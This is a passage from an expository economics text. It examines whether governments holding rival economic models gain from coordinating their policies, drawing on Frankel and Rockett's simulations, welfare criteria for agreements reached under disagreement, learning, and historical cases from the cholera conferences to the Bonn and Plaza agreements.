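Frankel and Rockett put no such limit on the agreement. Their governments can choose a tailored package, and in this example a simple one is available: both can scale back what they are doing. If the policies become $k$ and $-k$, each government expects a loss of

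$$(1 - 0.5k)^2 + (0.5 + V_b)k^2$$

Choosing the best $k$ gives the following results.

| Variance of the spillover, $V_b$ | Expected loss, alone | Expected loss, both do nothing | Best scale, $k$ | Expected loss, both scale back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.857 |

When the spillover is certain, scaling both policies back to two thirds lowers each government's expected loss from 0.75 to 0.667, while doing nothing raises it to 1. The gain from scaling back is $(V_b + 0.25)^2/(V_b + 0.75)$, which is positive at every level of uncertainty and grows as uncertainty increases. Governments with opposite views can therefore always gain from an agreement here. The threshold of 0.25 exists because Hefeker and Neugart require both countries to adopt the same policy. Their result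 is still useful where negotiators can only get a common policy, such as a single limit on budget deficits for every member of a union. Two governments that want to move in opposite directions will then often prefer no rule.

Scaling back is also a good example of an agreement that survives the second proposition. When the two governments move from +1 and −1 to two thirds of those amounts, the loss of each changes by

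$$-\frac{5d^2 - 6d + 2.5}{9}$$

where $d$ is the true average own effect minus the true average spillover for the first government, and the reverse of this for the second. The numerator is never below 0.7, so both countries gain whatever the true averages are. A true $V_b$ above zero only adds to the gain. The governments do have to be roughly right about the risk in their own policies, since the guarantee disappears if $V_a$ is really below 0.36. Both were taking so much risk that they benefit from doing less, even though one of them may be pushing in the wrong direction. The earlier deal had no such protection, because it moved the two policies further apart.

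### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Economists usually approve of a change if everyone affected prefers it. By this standard, called the *Pareto principle*, every deal the parties sign willingly is an improvement, including deals that leave both worse off.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin objected to the principle on these grounds in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), which he wrote in 1997. He uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on what they prefer but not on their reasons. He imagines a poor, traditional country that could have a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to end, and expects the bridge to sweep it away by bringing in foreign goods and techniques. The other group loves the old way of life and expects only a little more convenience. Both groups therefore want the bridge. Mongin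 argues that their agreement does not count in favour of building it, and that an international organisation should not use it as a reason to pay for the construction. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two confident sides that agree to go to war.

The two disagreements in the bridge case cancel out. Suppose the first group puts the chance of great change at 70 percent and the second at 30 percent. Each group then thinks it has a 70 percent chance of getting what it wants. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of rational choice, people who differ in both beliefs and tastes will agree in this way in infinitely many cases.

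He argues that an observer needs a reason to favour one option and has to find it in the reasons of the people concerned. When those reasons conflict, the observer has no ground for either siding with the shared preference or opposing it. As a first attempt at a repair, he proposes that unanimous preferences should bind the observer if and only if people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind them. No agreement between parties with different models passes this test, so it does not support even scaling back, which helps both governments whatever the true average effects are. The test also requires governments to agree on utilities, which is demanding when each cares about its own country.

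Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to trades that depend on differences in belief. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, swapping fruit helps both, because tastes cannot be mistaken. But suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They would each bet a dollar on the price, although no single belief could make both of them want the bet.

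Under their definition, one arrangement dominates another if two conditions hold. First, everyone who would be better or worse off under one than the other in at least one possible state of the world must prefer the first arrangement. Second, there must be a single belief that they could all hold and still prefer it. The second condition allows people with different beliefs to share risk. For example, an inventor may think her company has a 90 percent chance of success, while an investor may think the chance is 30 percent. If the investor provides a million dollars in return for half the profit, both would still want the deal if they both believed the chance was 90 percent.

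This test is harder to apply to a coordination agreement than to a bet. In the deal at 0.30 and 0.65, no belief makes both parties better off if the spillover is assumed to be the same in both directions. But a belief can also include a different spillover for each direction. If party 2's policy helps party 1 by 0.5 per unit and party 1's policy harms party 2 by the same amount, both gain exactly what they expected, and the deal passes. Such a belief can always be constructed in Frankel and Rockett's framework by combining the American model for America with the European model for Europe, because each government's loss depends only on the effects in its own country. The test can therefore reject an agreement of this kind only if someone first decides which beliefs are reasonable, for example by ruling out spillovers of opposite sign between two similar economies.

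Two other criteria use only beliefs that the parties hold, or mixtures of these. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) requires every party to prefer the change under every party's beliefs. The deal at 0.30 and 0.65 fails this test because party 2 loses under party 1's model.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) calls an outcome efficient if it is efficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, and inefficient if it is inefficient under every such average. The paper also gives a version based on a measure of total welfare, in which one outcome is worse than another if its expected welfare is lower under every average. If total welfare is the combined loss with its sign reversed, the deal at 0.30 and 0.65 fails again, because it raises the combined loss by 0.043 to 0.111 under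 every average of the two models.

The table applies these tests to three agreements. In the last two columns, the governments hold Hefeker and Neugart's opposite views and $V_b$ is zero.

| Test | Deal at 0.30 and 0.65 | Both scale back to two thirds | Both do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party prefers it by its own belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mongin's proposed repair | No support | No support | No support |
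| Gilboa and colleagues | Depends on which beliefs count | Yes | No |
| Gayer and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Brunnermeier and colleagues, combined loss | No | Yes | Yes |

Doing nothing passes only the last test. If the first government is right, its loss without an agreement is 0.75, while the second government's is 2.75 because its policy makes its own problem worse. If both do nothing, the combined loss falls from 3.5 to 2, and the same is true if the second government is right. Neither will sign, because each expects its own loss to rise and thinks that only the other would benefit. An agreement can therefore pass a test based on combined loss even though both parties would refuse it.

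All these tests rely on the parties' beliefs, expressed as probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting definition may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities, like the parties in the last section who prepared for the worst case.

### What consent settles

A defender of these agreements can reply that consent means respecting people's own beliefs. If two governments know they disagree and still want to sign, outsiders who call the agreement spurious are replacing the governments' judgement with their own. Economic theory gives this reply some support. Gilboa and colleagues describe a view in which subjective probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of what people prefer. On that view, a difference in beliefs deserves the same respect as a difference in tastes.

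They reject this view because people treat beliefs and tastes differently. A person may ask an expert how likely something is, but not what to enjoy. People also criticise a bet because the odds are unreasonable, and change their own estimates when they learn more. If a belief can be mistaken, a preference that rests on it can be mistaken too.

Mongin answers the reply by separating two principles. One is that a decision is legitimate if the people it binds have made it. The other is that a shared preference shows which option is better. Voters may unanimously elect a president for strategic reasons even though many of them would have preferred someone else. The election is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the winner was the best candidate. In *Le libéralisme, deus ex machina de l'économie du bien-être* (2008), Mongin disputes the economist Wolfelsperger's defence of the Pareto principle,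 which appeals to liberal philosophy.

Consent still matters under this distinction because it can give the parties the right to sign an agreement, even if it gives no one else a reason to think the agreement will work. Gilboa also made only limited claims for his own criterion, saying in an interview for the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015) that the paper gave reasons to rethink economists' standard analysis but did not offer practical advice on regulating markets.

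Consent also counts for less when the loss falls on people who did not sign. A government commits citizens who may hold quite different beliefs, and a company may put people at risk who are not its customers. The reply works best for parties that gamble only with their own outcomes.

### Settling the model before the policy

If conflicting models cause the trouble, the parties could try to agree on a model first. Frankel and Rockett suggest that governments bargain over the size of the effects and then choose the best policies under the compromise, because under certain conditions a weighted average of two estimates is more accurate than either one. They conclude that finance ministers might make better use of their meetings by debating how the world works, not only what they want each other to do.

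It is not obvious what the parties should average. In the invented case, one believes the spillover is +0.5 and the other believes it is −0.5. If they average the two numbers, they get zero and choose 0.5 each. If they treat the two models as equally likely, the average is still zero but the variance is 0.25, so they choose 0.444 each. The answers differ because the expected loss depends on the square of the spillover, which averages 0.25 across the two models. Frankel and Rockett find the same difficulty in their larger model, where the best policy depends on products of effects, and averaging the effects before multiplying them gives a different result from averaging the products.

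In the example, the second compromise gives a lower combined loss than acting alone in all three rows of the first table. But if the parties keep their original beliefs, both will reject it. Party 1 expects a loss of 0.309 under the compromise and 0.249 acting alone, and party 2 expects 0.802 and 0.692. Frankel and Rockett assume that governments will follow the compromise to avoid returning to non-cooperative policy, but here both parties would prefer to return to it. To follow the compromise, they would have to change their minds about the model or commit to the procedure before knowing its result.

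Averaging can also lose information the parties have. Mongin gives the example of an urn with few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Anyone who has drawn a white ball says 10 percent, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10 percent, the average is 10 percent. But both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even.

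In the urn case, the two people can correct the mistake by telling each other their estimates. Each then realises that the other drew a white ball, and both revise their estimates. Parties that disagree because they have seen different evidence should therefore exchange the evidence, or at least announce their estimates and revise them, before anyone takes an average. This is less useful if they disagree because they started from different beliefs.

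All of this assumes that the parties are honest about their models. Hefeker and Neugart cite a warning from Ostry and Ghosh that negotiating countries have a reason to exaggerate the harm others do to them, to justify asking for larger concessions. Hefeker and Neugart leave this problem out of their own model. Frankel and Rockett likewise assume that each government reveals its true model when it bargains.

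Averaging makes the temptation worse. If policy follows the average of the two stated spillovers, party 1 can raise the average to its own belief of +0.5 by claiming +1.5. Party 2 can then lower it to −0.5 by claiming −2.5, and party 1 can reply with +3.5. The claims never converge, and soon no one can infer from them what either party believes.

Frankel and Rockett note that each government could infer the other's model from its policies, so past behaviour provides a check on what a party claims to believe. In the example, party 1 chose 0.353 when party 2 was doing 0.588, which is the best reply if the spillover is +0.5. If party 1 had really believed the spillover was +1.5, it would have chosen only 0.059. Party 2 can work this out if it knows party 1's goals and costs, though in a real negotiation it may have to guess these too.

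Hefeker and Neugart discuss two ways to avoid relying on the parties' own claims. Ostry and Ghosh proposed the first, in which an independent body such as the International Monetary Fund persuades governments of the right model. This can work only if the governments regard the body as impartial. In the second, countries experiment with different policies, and those whose policies fail receive compensation from the rest, so that no country bears the whole loss from a failed experiment.

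## Simulations with rival economic models, without and with learning

An agreement between parties with mistaken beliefs can do harm, but we can't work out from theory alone how often it will, or how badly. In the 1980s economists tried to find out with simulations. They took econometric models that governments and forecasters used, and used one as the first government's beliefs, another as the second government's, and a third as the true model of the economy.

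### Twelve answers to the same question

For a March 1986 conference at the Brookings Institution in Washington, Ralph Bryant and Dale Henderson asked the teams behind twelve leading models of the world economy to simulate the same policy changes. One pair of simulations raised the money supply by 4 percent, first in the United States and then in the other industrial countries of the OECD. Another pair raised government spending by 1 percent of GNP. All other policies stayed fixed. Frankel (1986), in *The Sources of Disagreement Among International Macro Models*, compared the results for the second year after each change. These are seven of the twelve results for the American monetary expansion.

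| Model | Output in the US | US current account | Output in the rest of the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (US Federal Reserve) | +1.5% | −$3.1 billion | −0.7% |
| OECD (the organisation's own model) | +1.6% | −$8.4 billion | +0.3% |
| LINK (Project Link) | +1.0% | −$5.9 billion | −0.1% |
| Liverpool (Patrick Minford) | +0.1% | −$13.0 billion | 0.0% |
| MSG (McKibbin and Sachs) | +0.3% | +$2.6 billion | +0.4% |
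| VAR (Sims and Litterman) | +3.0% | +$4.9 billion | +0.4% |
| MINIMOD (a small approximation of MCM) | +1.0% | +$2.8 billion | −0.2% |

Even the domestic effect differs by a factor of thirty between the Liverpool and VAR models. The spillover is negative in seven of the twelve models, though only slightly in some, and positive in the other five. The models give more consistent results for government spending. Higher American government spending raises American output in all twelve, by 0.4 to 2.1 percent, and raises output abroad in ten.

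The models differ on the effects of looser money because it makes the dollar cheaper, which helps American exports, but also raises American demand for imports. The standard theory of the time, the Mundell-Fleming model, implies that the first effect is larger. Lower interest rates drive capital out of the country, and under floating exchange rates a net outflow of capital must be matched by a stronger trade balance. Other countries then lose sales. But the American current account got worse in eight of the eleven econometric models for which a figure was reported. Frankel's explanation is that investors in these models expect the dollar to recover after its fall, so they bring capital in despite the lower interest rates, and this inflow finances a trade deficit.

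### How the simulations work

Frankel and Rockett used the eight models that reported everything they needed. They started with monetary policy alone and two parties, the United States and the rest of the OECD, which they call Europe. They took the targets for output and the current account, and the weights on them, from Oudiz and Sachs.

Each simulation first assigns each government a model and finds the non-cooperative policies that follow. It then finds the bargain, which is the pair of policies with the largest product of the two governments' expected gains. The product is zero if either government expects to gain nothing, so both must expect to gain from the bargain. Finally, the simulation calculates how moving from the non-cooperative policies to the bargain would affect each country if a given model were true. There are eight options for each government's model and eight for the true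 model, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations.

Frankel and Rockett print the bargains for six of the models, which make 36 pairs of beliefs. In 9 pairs, the governments agreed that both should expand their money supplies, and in 5 that both should contract. In 12 pairs, Europe expanded while the United States contracted, and in 8 they did the opposite. Economists who called for "more coordination" in the 1980s could therefore have meant contradictory policies, depending on which model they trusted.

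### One bargain in detail

Suppose the United States believes the Federal Reserve's MCM model and Europe believes the OECD's model. Output starts about 5 percent below target in the United States and 10.7 percent below target in Europe. Acting alone, the United States raises its money supply by about 10.5 percent and Europe by about 46 percent. Both would still like more output, but each worries about what expanding further alone would do to its current account. They agree to expand together, by another 0.36 percent in the United States and 1.59 percent in Europe.

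The table shows how much this agreement reduces each country's loss under six possible true models. Negative numbers mean the loss rises. The units have no simple meaning, so only the relative sizes matter.

| True model | Gain for the United States | Gain for Europe |
|---|---|---|
| MCM (the American belief) | 0.0002 | −0.0495 |
| OECD (the European belief) | −0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| LINK | 0.0109 | 0.0080 |
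| MSG | −0.0133 | −0.1425 |
| VAR | −0.33 | −0.91 |
| Liverpool | −0.32 | −1.30 |

Each government necessarily gains if its own model is true, but its partner then loses. Both gain if LINK is true and lose under the remaining three models. The possible losses are also far larger than the gains either government expected. Europe expects to gain 0.0011 from the agreement but could lose more than a thousand times as much.

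The losses are large because the two governments' policies already miss their targets by a wide margin before they negotiate. In the VAR and Liverpool models, an extra 1 percent of European money raises American output by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. After a European expansion of 46 percent, American output would be about 17 percent above target under VAR and 14 percent above it under Liverpool. Europe's current account would overshoot its target by more than 12 percent of GNP in both. The agreement moves policy slightly further in the same direction, and because losses grow with the square of the gap between outcome and target, even a small move adds a large loss when the gap is already wide.

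### The counts

Frankel and Rockett repeated this for all 512 combinations. They then gave each government a second policy, public spending, and a third target, inflation. They also counted separately the 336 combinations in which the American model, the European model and the true model all differ.

| Policies and combinations | US gains | US losses | Europe gains | Europe losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
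| Money only, all 512 | 289 | 206 | 297 | 198 |
| Money only, three different models | 168 | 156 | 170 | 154 |
| Money and spending, all 512 | 282 | 228 | 283 | 219 |
| Money and spending, three different models | 183 | 153 | 166 | 170 |

The combinations missing from the rows had no effect to four decimal places. For money and spending, the paper's abstract mistakenly reports 183 American gains out of 512, instead of 282. The figure of 183 belongs to the 336 combinations in the last row. The text's 282 gains, 228 losses and 2 cases without effect add up to 512, while the abstract's figures leave 101 combinations unexplained.

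In the first row, the United States gains 56 percent of the time. This makes coordination look slightly better than it is, because in 64 of the 512 combinations the American government holds the true model and cannot lose. In the other 448, it gains in 225 to 230 and loses in 206, so a government whose model is wrong has roughly even odds of gaining. The version published in 1988 has 1,000 combinations, and the United States gains in 546 of them, nearly the same share.

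Frankel's earlier paper applied the method to a central bank and a finance ministry in one country. The two have identical goals and disagree only about the model, so any harm must come from their beliefs. With eleven models, there are 1,210 combinations in which they disagree. According to the abstract, bargaining raised welfare in 819 of these, but the text gives 667 gains and 477 losses. It also gives 490 gains among the 990 combinations with three different models. Even if all 220 other combinations were gains, the total would be only 710, so the abstract's figure must be wrong if that count is right.

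With three different models, Frankel found 490 gains and 471 losses. He suggests that gains are slightly more common because a bargain between two governments works somewhat like an average of their models, and this average tends to lie closer to a third model than either one does alone. If so, the benefit comes from combining beliefs.

### What the counts leave out

Counting gains and losses gives a trivial gain the same weight as a disastrous loss. In the MCM and OECD case, the United States gains under two of the six models and loses under four. If each model is equally likely to be true, its average result is a loss of about 0.11, several hundred times the gain it expected. Other bargains might have large gains and small losses, which the count would also hide.

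Giving every model equal weight is also hard to defend when some of them behave strangely. In the Liverpool model, an increase in European money raises American output sixteen times as much as the same percentage increase in American money. In the VAR model, which is a set of statistical regularities with no economic theory built in, a rise in American spending worsens the current accounts of both the United States and the rest of the OECD. Frankel himself took such results as a sign that models of this kind may be of little use for judging new policies. Removing both models from the detailed case eliminates the worst losses, but the United States and Europe still lose on average. If MSG is removed as well, the United States gains slightly and Europe still loses.

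Frankel and Rockett anticipated that readers would dismiss results from models they disliked. They answered that governments might still believe those models. For example, if the United States followed the Liverpool model and Europe followed the VAR model, coordination would do harm according to all the other models.

The results are less sensitive to the governments' goals. When Frankel and Rockett changed the weights or the output targets, the United States gained in between 154 and 180 of the 336 combinations, and Europe in between 156 and 178.

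A more serious problem is that the simulations extrapolate far beyond the policy changes the models were run on. The Brookings teams simulated a 4 percent increase in money. Frankel and Rockett assume that the effects stay proportional however large the policy is, and so arrive at a European expansion of 46 percent. In their most extreme case, with the United States following Liverpool and Europe following the OECD model, European money nearly doubles while American money falls by more than 100 percent, which is impossible. Real governments would reconsider long before this point. The simulations are therefore better evidence that harm from coordination is not rare than of its size or exact frequency.

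Gerald Holtham and Andrew Hughes Hallett objected to the kind of bargain that the simulated governments accept. They called a bargain weak if a government's own model predicts that its partner will lose. They thought sensible governments would avoid weak bargains, because such a partner may well back out when the losses appear. Each government would therefore have to expect both to gain. Gayer and colleagues later proposed the same requirement as a test of welfare. In 1992 the *American Economic Review* published a comment by Holtham and Hughes Hallett and a reply by Frankel, Scott Erwin and Rockett.

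In the detailed case, their rule would block the agreement because the American model predicts a European loss of 0.0495 and the European model predicts an American loss of 0.0003. By refusing the agreement, both countries forgo a small gain if LINK is true and avoid a loss if MSG, VAR or Liverpool is true. But the rule only works when the parties disagree. If both governments believe the same wrong model, each expects both to gain, and the rule allows the agreement.

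### Governments that doubt their models

Each simulated government also treats its own model as certain and sticks to it whatever happens. Holtham and Hughes Hallett were among those who thought this unreasonable, and in 1988 Frankel tried adding two kinds of doubt.

In the first version, each government still trusts its own model but has to guess which model the other believes, treating all eight as equally likely. This made coordination slightly less successful. The United States gained in 265 combinations and lost in 245, and the other countries gained in 264 and lost in 246. Frankel tentatively suggests that governments have less left to gain from coordinating once they have learned each other's models.

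In the second, both governments doubt their own models as well, so they act on the average of the effects in all eight. Without coordination, the United States expands its money supply by 6.97 percent and the other countries contract theirs by 3.81 percent. Coordination then lowers the American money supply by 3.87 percent, which undoes more than half of the expansion, and raises the others' by 5.11 percent, which turns their contraction into a small expansion. The agreement helps the United States under five of the eight possible true models and hurts it under three, and the split for the other countries is the same.

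That is better than the 56 and 58 percent in the original exercise, but eight results are a small sample. If a coin toss decided each one, there would be five or more gains 36 percent of the time. Holtham and Hughes Hallett, whom Frankel quotes, ran their own simulations and concluded the opposite: "There is no advantage in using a synthetic model". Averaged models produced nearly as many losses as the worst of the individual ones.

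Averaging the models did more than the coordination that followed. When both governments switched to the compromise model but kept acting alone, the United States gained in 334 of the 512 combinations and lost in 178, while the others gained in 301 and lost in 211. When they also coordinated, both gained slightly less often, the United States in 317 combinations and the others in 296.

Frankel also compared the gain from coordinating with the gain from using the true model. Suppose the Liverpool model is true and Europe knows it, but the United States believes MCM. Switching to the true model would lower the American loss by 2.41. If both countries already knew that Liverpool was true, coordinating would lower the American loss by only about 0.013. In the reverse case, where MCM is true and the United States believes Liverpool, switching would lower the loss by 8.09 and coordination would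 lower it by almost nothing. The potential gain from coordination was substantial only under MSG.

These comparisons use the same exaggerated policies as the original simulations, which make mistakes look very harmful. Still, the gap is wide enough to support Frankel's advice that governments should exchange information and work together on better models, even if they don't coordinate their policies.

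Ghosh and Masson's 1988 estimates, which used MINIMOD, were much more favourable to coordination. The governments in their simulations weigh several possible models instead of relying on one. But Ghosh and Masson judge the agreement by the governments' own probabilities, and by that standard, governments that account for all their uncertainty cannot expect to lose from coordinating. Frankel and Rockett judge it by models that the governments had ruled out. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that coordination is much safer when the truth is among the possibilities the governments take seriously.

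### What learning changes

Governments that start with the wrong model still see the results of their policies, and if output keeps falling short of forecasts, they have a reason to revise the model. Ghosh and Masson's warning that active policy can cause large losses, coordinated or not, applies to governments that never revise a wrong model. In *Model Uncertainty, Learning, and the Gains from Coordination* (1991), they found that coordinated policy does best when governments learn from results.

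Bayes' rule is the standard way to describe such learning. A government starts by giving each candidate model a probability. After each outcome, it calculates how likely that outcome was under each model, then raises the probability of the models that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others.

The invented case from the first section illustrates the steps. The own effect is 1, and the parties prefer less effort. They consider two possible spillovers, +0.5 and −0.5, and start out 90 percent sure of +0.5, but the true spillover is −0.5. Each round they choose the policy that looks best for that round, then see how far short of the goal they fell. Random events typically move this shortfall by 0.25 in either direction.

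In the first round, parties that coordinate set their policies at 0.459. They should then fall 0.311 short of the goal if the spillover is +0.5, and 0.770 short if it is −0.5. Suppose random events cancel out and the shortfall is exactly 0.770. This result is 0.185 times as likely under the +0.5 model as under the −0.5 model, so the parties multiply their original odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the +0.5 model by 0.185 and get 1.67 to 1. Their confidence in that model, which is wrong, falls from 90 to 63 percent.

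The table continues the example for four rounds, again assuming neither good nor bad luck. The losses leave out the effect of random events, which is the same in every case.

| Round | Belief in +0.5, alone | Policy, alone | True loss, alone | Belief in +0.5, agreed | Policy, agreed | True loss, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.417 | 0.800 | 90% | 0.459 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.456 | 0.804 | 63% | 0.450 | 0.803 |
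| 3 | 30% | 0.556 | 0.830 | 25% | 0.428 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.652 | 0.879 | 7% | 0.410 | 0.800 |

Without learning, the parties would repeat the first round forever, and coordinating would leave them slightly worse off every time. With learning, coordinating already makes them better off in the second round, and by the fourth the gain is 0.079 for each party.

Learning makes the parties worse off if they act alone. At first, each wrongly believes that the other's policy helps, so both hold back. Once they discover that the other's policy does harm, each works harder to offset it, and their losses rise toward 0.889. An agreement lets them use the same discovery to hold back together. Similarly, in Frankel's simulations, the United States occasionally lost by switching to the correct model because the other country then changed its policy in a way that hurt the United States.

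How much this helps in practice depends on how fast governments learn. Frankel assumed in his 1986 paper that they hardly revise their models, and thought that governments with very different starting beliefs would probably need a prohibitive amount of new data to reach agreement. Frankel and Rockett argue that if governments do learn from experience, their continuing disagreement shows either that they learn slowly or that the economy changes too quickly for them to catch up.

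The example supports their caution. If random events are twice as large, each round provides only a quarter as much evidence, so the parties need about twelve rounds instead of three. When each round is a year of economic data, that is longer than most governments last. If the effect changes during that time, it may never become clear.

Bayes' rule also only shifts probability among the models on the list. Suppose the parties had considered spillovers of +0.5 and +0.3 but the truth was still −0.5. They would soon become nearly certain of +0.3, because it fits the results less badly, and their shared error would look like the product of careful learning. It is sensible to check that the best model on the list predicts accurately, and not just better than the others.

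### Learning by acting alike or differently

In the example, the parties learn more about which model is right when policies are larger, because the gap between the two models' predictions equals the size of the other party's policy. Parties acting alone learned faster in the third round because their policies were larger, but those policies also led to higher losses.

Whether the parties should act alike depends on what they need to learn. If both always set the same policy $x$, each sees only the total effect $(a + b)x$ and cannot separate the own effect from the spillover. An own effect of 1 and a spillover of 0.5 look the same as an own effect of 1.2 and a spillover of 0.3. This may not matter when identical parties set a common policy, because the best common policy depends only on the sum $a + b$, at least when the effects are certain enough to ignore their variances. Acting alike also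 gives two observations of that sum each round, so random events that hit the parties separately partly cancel out.

If the parties want to know how much each is affecting the other, they have to act differently for a while. Comparing their results then shows only the difference between a policy's effect on the party that adopts it (the own effect) and its effect on the other party (the spillover), because the less active party also benefits from what its neighbour does. Suppose the own effect is 1, the spillover is 0.5 and each party's goal is 1. If one party sets its policy at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, the first ends up 0.2 short of its goal and the second 0.3 short. An observer who ignored the spillover would conclude that an extra 0.2 of policy closes 0.1 of the gap, an effect of 0.5 per unit. The true own effect is twice that, and if both parties did more, each would gain 1.5 per unit.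 To measure the sum of the own effect and the spillover, the parties have to change their policies together and compare the results before and after.

In *Caution or Activism?* (*Macroeconomic Dynamics*, 2007), Ellison, Sarno and Vilmunen studied two central banks that learn about the economy as they set policy. They found that active policy is best if the banks coordinate, but cautious policy is best if they do not, because a bank that responds strongly then exposes itself to manipulation by the other. This goes against the simple reading of Brainard's result, in which uncertainty is a reason for everyone to do less. An agreement can also help the parties learn by making it safe for them to act more strongly.

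In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2015) model a federation whose districts want somewhat different policies. Each district chooses whether to experiment and with which policy. A successful experiment is more useful to a neighbour if it is close to the policy the neighbour wants, so the districts would do best as a group if they tried similar policies. When they decide separately, they choose policies that are less alike. Each would rather have the others run the experiments, and trying a policy that its neighbours don't want to copy gives them less reason to free-ride. Variety in the policies that separate governments try is therefore not always a sign that they are learning efficiently.

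Their remedy is for the central government to impose a common policy only after the districts have experimented. Each district then has a reason to experiment, and to choose something the others could accept, because its own policy may become the common one. This competition can lead to more experiments and make them more similar. The remedy also reverses the order in Frankel and Rockett's simulations, where governments settle the policy first and find out afterwards whether their models were right.

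## The historical record of coordinated policy

In Callander and Harstad's sequence, districts experiment before anyone imposes a common rule. Something roughly similar happened in the nineteenth century, when European states tried their own defences against cholera for decades before agreeing on common ones. By contrast, governments signed the agreements of 1978, 1985 and 1987 before learning what their effects would be.

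### Cholera and the sanitary conferences

Ships could carry cholera between countries, so weak precautions in one country endangered its neighbours, while strict quarantine delayed their trade. In 1851 European states met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference, hoping to harmonise their quarantine rules for ships. *The globalization of public health* treats this conference as the start of international health diplomacy. According to Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy*, the states achieved little and made no widespread commitment.

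The states disagreed about how cholera spread. Contagionists believed that it passed from person to person, and they favoured quarantine. Their opponents blamed filth and other local conditions, and wanted to clean up cities instead. Governments that held the second view thought their neighbours' quarantines burdened trade and protected nobody.

The scientific turning point came in 1883 and 1884, when Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes cholera. The seventh conference, held in Venice in 1892, produced the first International Sanitary Convention, which covered only cholera. According to *Early Multilateral Health Efforts*, states agreed in 1903 to set up a permanent health office and, meeting in Rome in 1907, settled the terms of its creation. According to Richard Cooper's history of public health, which Frankel and Rockett cite, governments could not cooperate until they agreed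 on how diseases spread.

The dates fit Cooper's account only loosely. Williams (2020), in *Comparing pandemics*, notes that scientific opinion on cholera still varied considerably between countries in the decade after Koch's breakthrough. States signed the Venice convention in that decade, so they reached a narrow agreement on one disease before the science was settled everywhere. Williams also discusses Ackerknecht's thesis that beliefs about cholera followed politics. Authoritarian states such as Prussia and Austria readily adopted quarantine, which their military and bureaucratic elites liked. If the thesis is right, political change may explain both the scientific consensus and the agreement.

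Experience of the disease may also have mattered. The introduction to Kirchhelle (2020), in *Laying the Foundations*, suggests that today's public health infrastructure might not exist without earlier epidemics. The conventions' effect on cholera is also hard to isolate, because cities were improving their water supplies and sewers in the same period.

### Bonn, 1978

When the leaders of seven industrial democracies met in Bonn on 16 and 17 July 1978, West Germany and the United States had opposite explanations for the world's economic trouble. The Spectator (1978) reported a week earlier that the Germans blamed their slow growth on American irresponsibility over oil and the dollar, while officials in Washington blamed the weak dollar on slow growth in other countries and thought Germany should have met the growth target it had accepted the year before. According to Time's *West Germans fear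 inflation more than U.S. displeasure*, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had promised 5 percent growth for 1977, but the economy grew by 2.4 percent.

The G7 (1978) declaration sets out a package of measures tailored to each country. Germany would propose measures worth up to 1 percent of GNP to its legislature by the end of August. France would raise its budget deficit by about 0.5 percent of GNP, and Japan would aim for growth 1.5 percentage points higher than the year before. The United States would fight inflation, cut its oil imports and raise its domestic oil price to the world level by the end of 1980. Britain listed a stimulus it had already given, so the summit cannot have caused it.

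Engelsberg Ideas' *The Bonn Summit and the road to globalisation* describes how Schmidt had resisted the expansion that President Carter and the British prime minister, James Callaghan, wanted. The package gave each side something its own diagnosis called for, with Germany getting American action on oil and the United States getting German stimulus. As in Frankel and Rockett's theory, the two governments could make a deal without first agreeing on a model.

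In 1979 the crisis in Iran sent oil prices up sharply, and governments came to care more about inflation than growth. Many Germans came to see the joint expansion as a mistake. In 1986 German policymakers cited that expansion in arguing against another deal, in which Germany would expand its budget while the United States cut its own.

Frankel (1990) suggests in *Obstacles to Coordination, and a Consideration of Two Proposals to Overcome Them* that the governments misjudged where their economies would stand once the policies took effect. Such a mistake can do harm even if everyone is right about the own effect and the spillover. In the invented example from the first section, both parties start one unit short of their goals and agree to raise their policies from 0.40 to 0.46. If they actually start only 0.8 short, the agreement raises each party's loss from 0.200 to 0.225. The agreement does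 harm whenever the true shortfall is below about 0.93, so an error of about 7 percent is enough.

Scholars disagree about how much the summit changed policy. *The EC at the Economic Summits* quotes Putnam and Bayne, who called the summit's results the "textbook case of international policy coordination". Eichengreen (2013) writes in *International Policy Coordination: The Long View* that the Carter administration pressed Germany and Japan for fiscal expansion but did not get the changes it sought. German regret is some evidence against him, since Germany would have had little to regret if it had not expanded. But the regret doesn't show how much of the later inflation came from the stimulus rather than oil.

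### Plaza and Louvre, 1985 to 1987

In the early 1980s, high American interest rates and a large tax cut drew in foreign capital and pushed up the dollar. By 1984 American manufacturers were struggling to export, and the dollar rose another 20 percent between the middle of that year and early 1985. Pressure for trade barriers grew in Congress. In September 1985 the finance ministers of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and announced that they wanted other currencies to rise against the dollar. Their central banks then sold dollars together.

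The dollar fell during 1985, but Eichengreen reports that economists disagree about why. Some think it had been in a bubble that was bound to burst. Others think the Plaza announcement persuaded investors that governments would change their policies. Eichengreen sees a problem with the second explanation, because governments changed little. James Baker, the American treasury secretary, kept urging Germany and Japan to expand their economies, with little success. The timing also suggests that the Plaza meeting was not the only cause, since the dollar had stopped rising months earlier.

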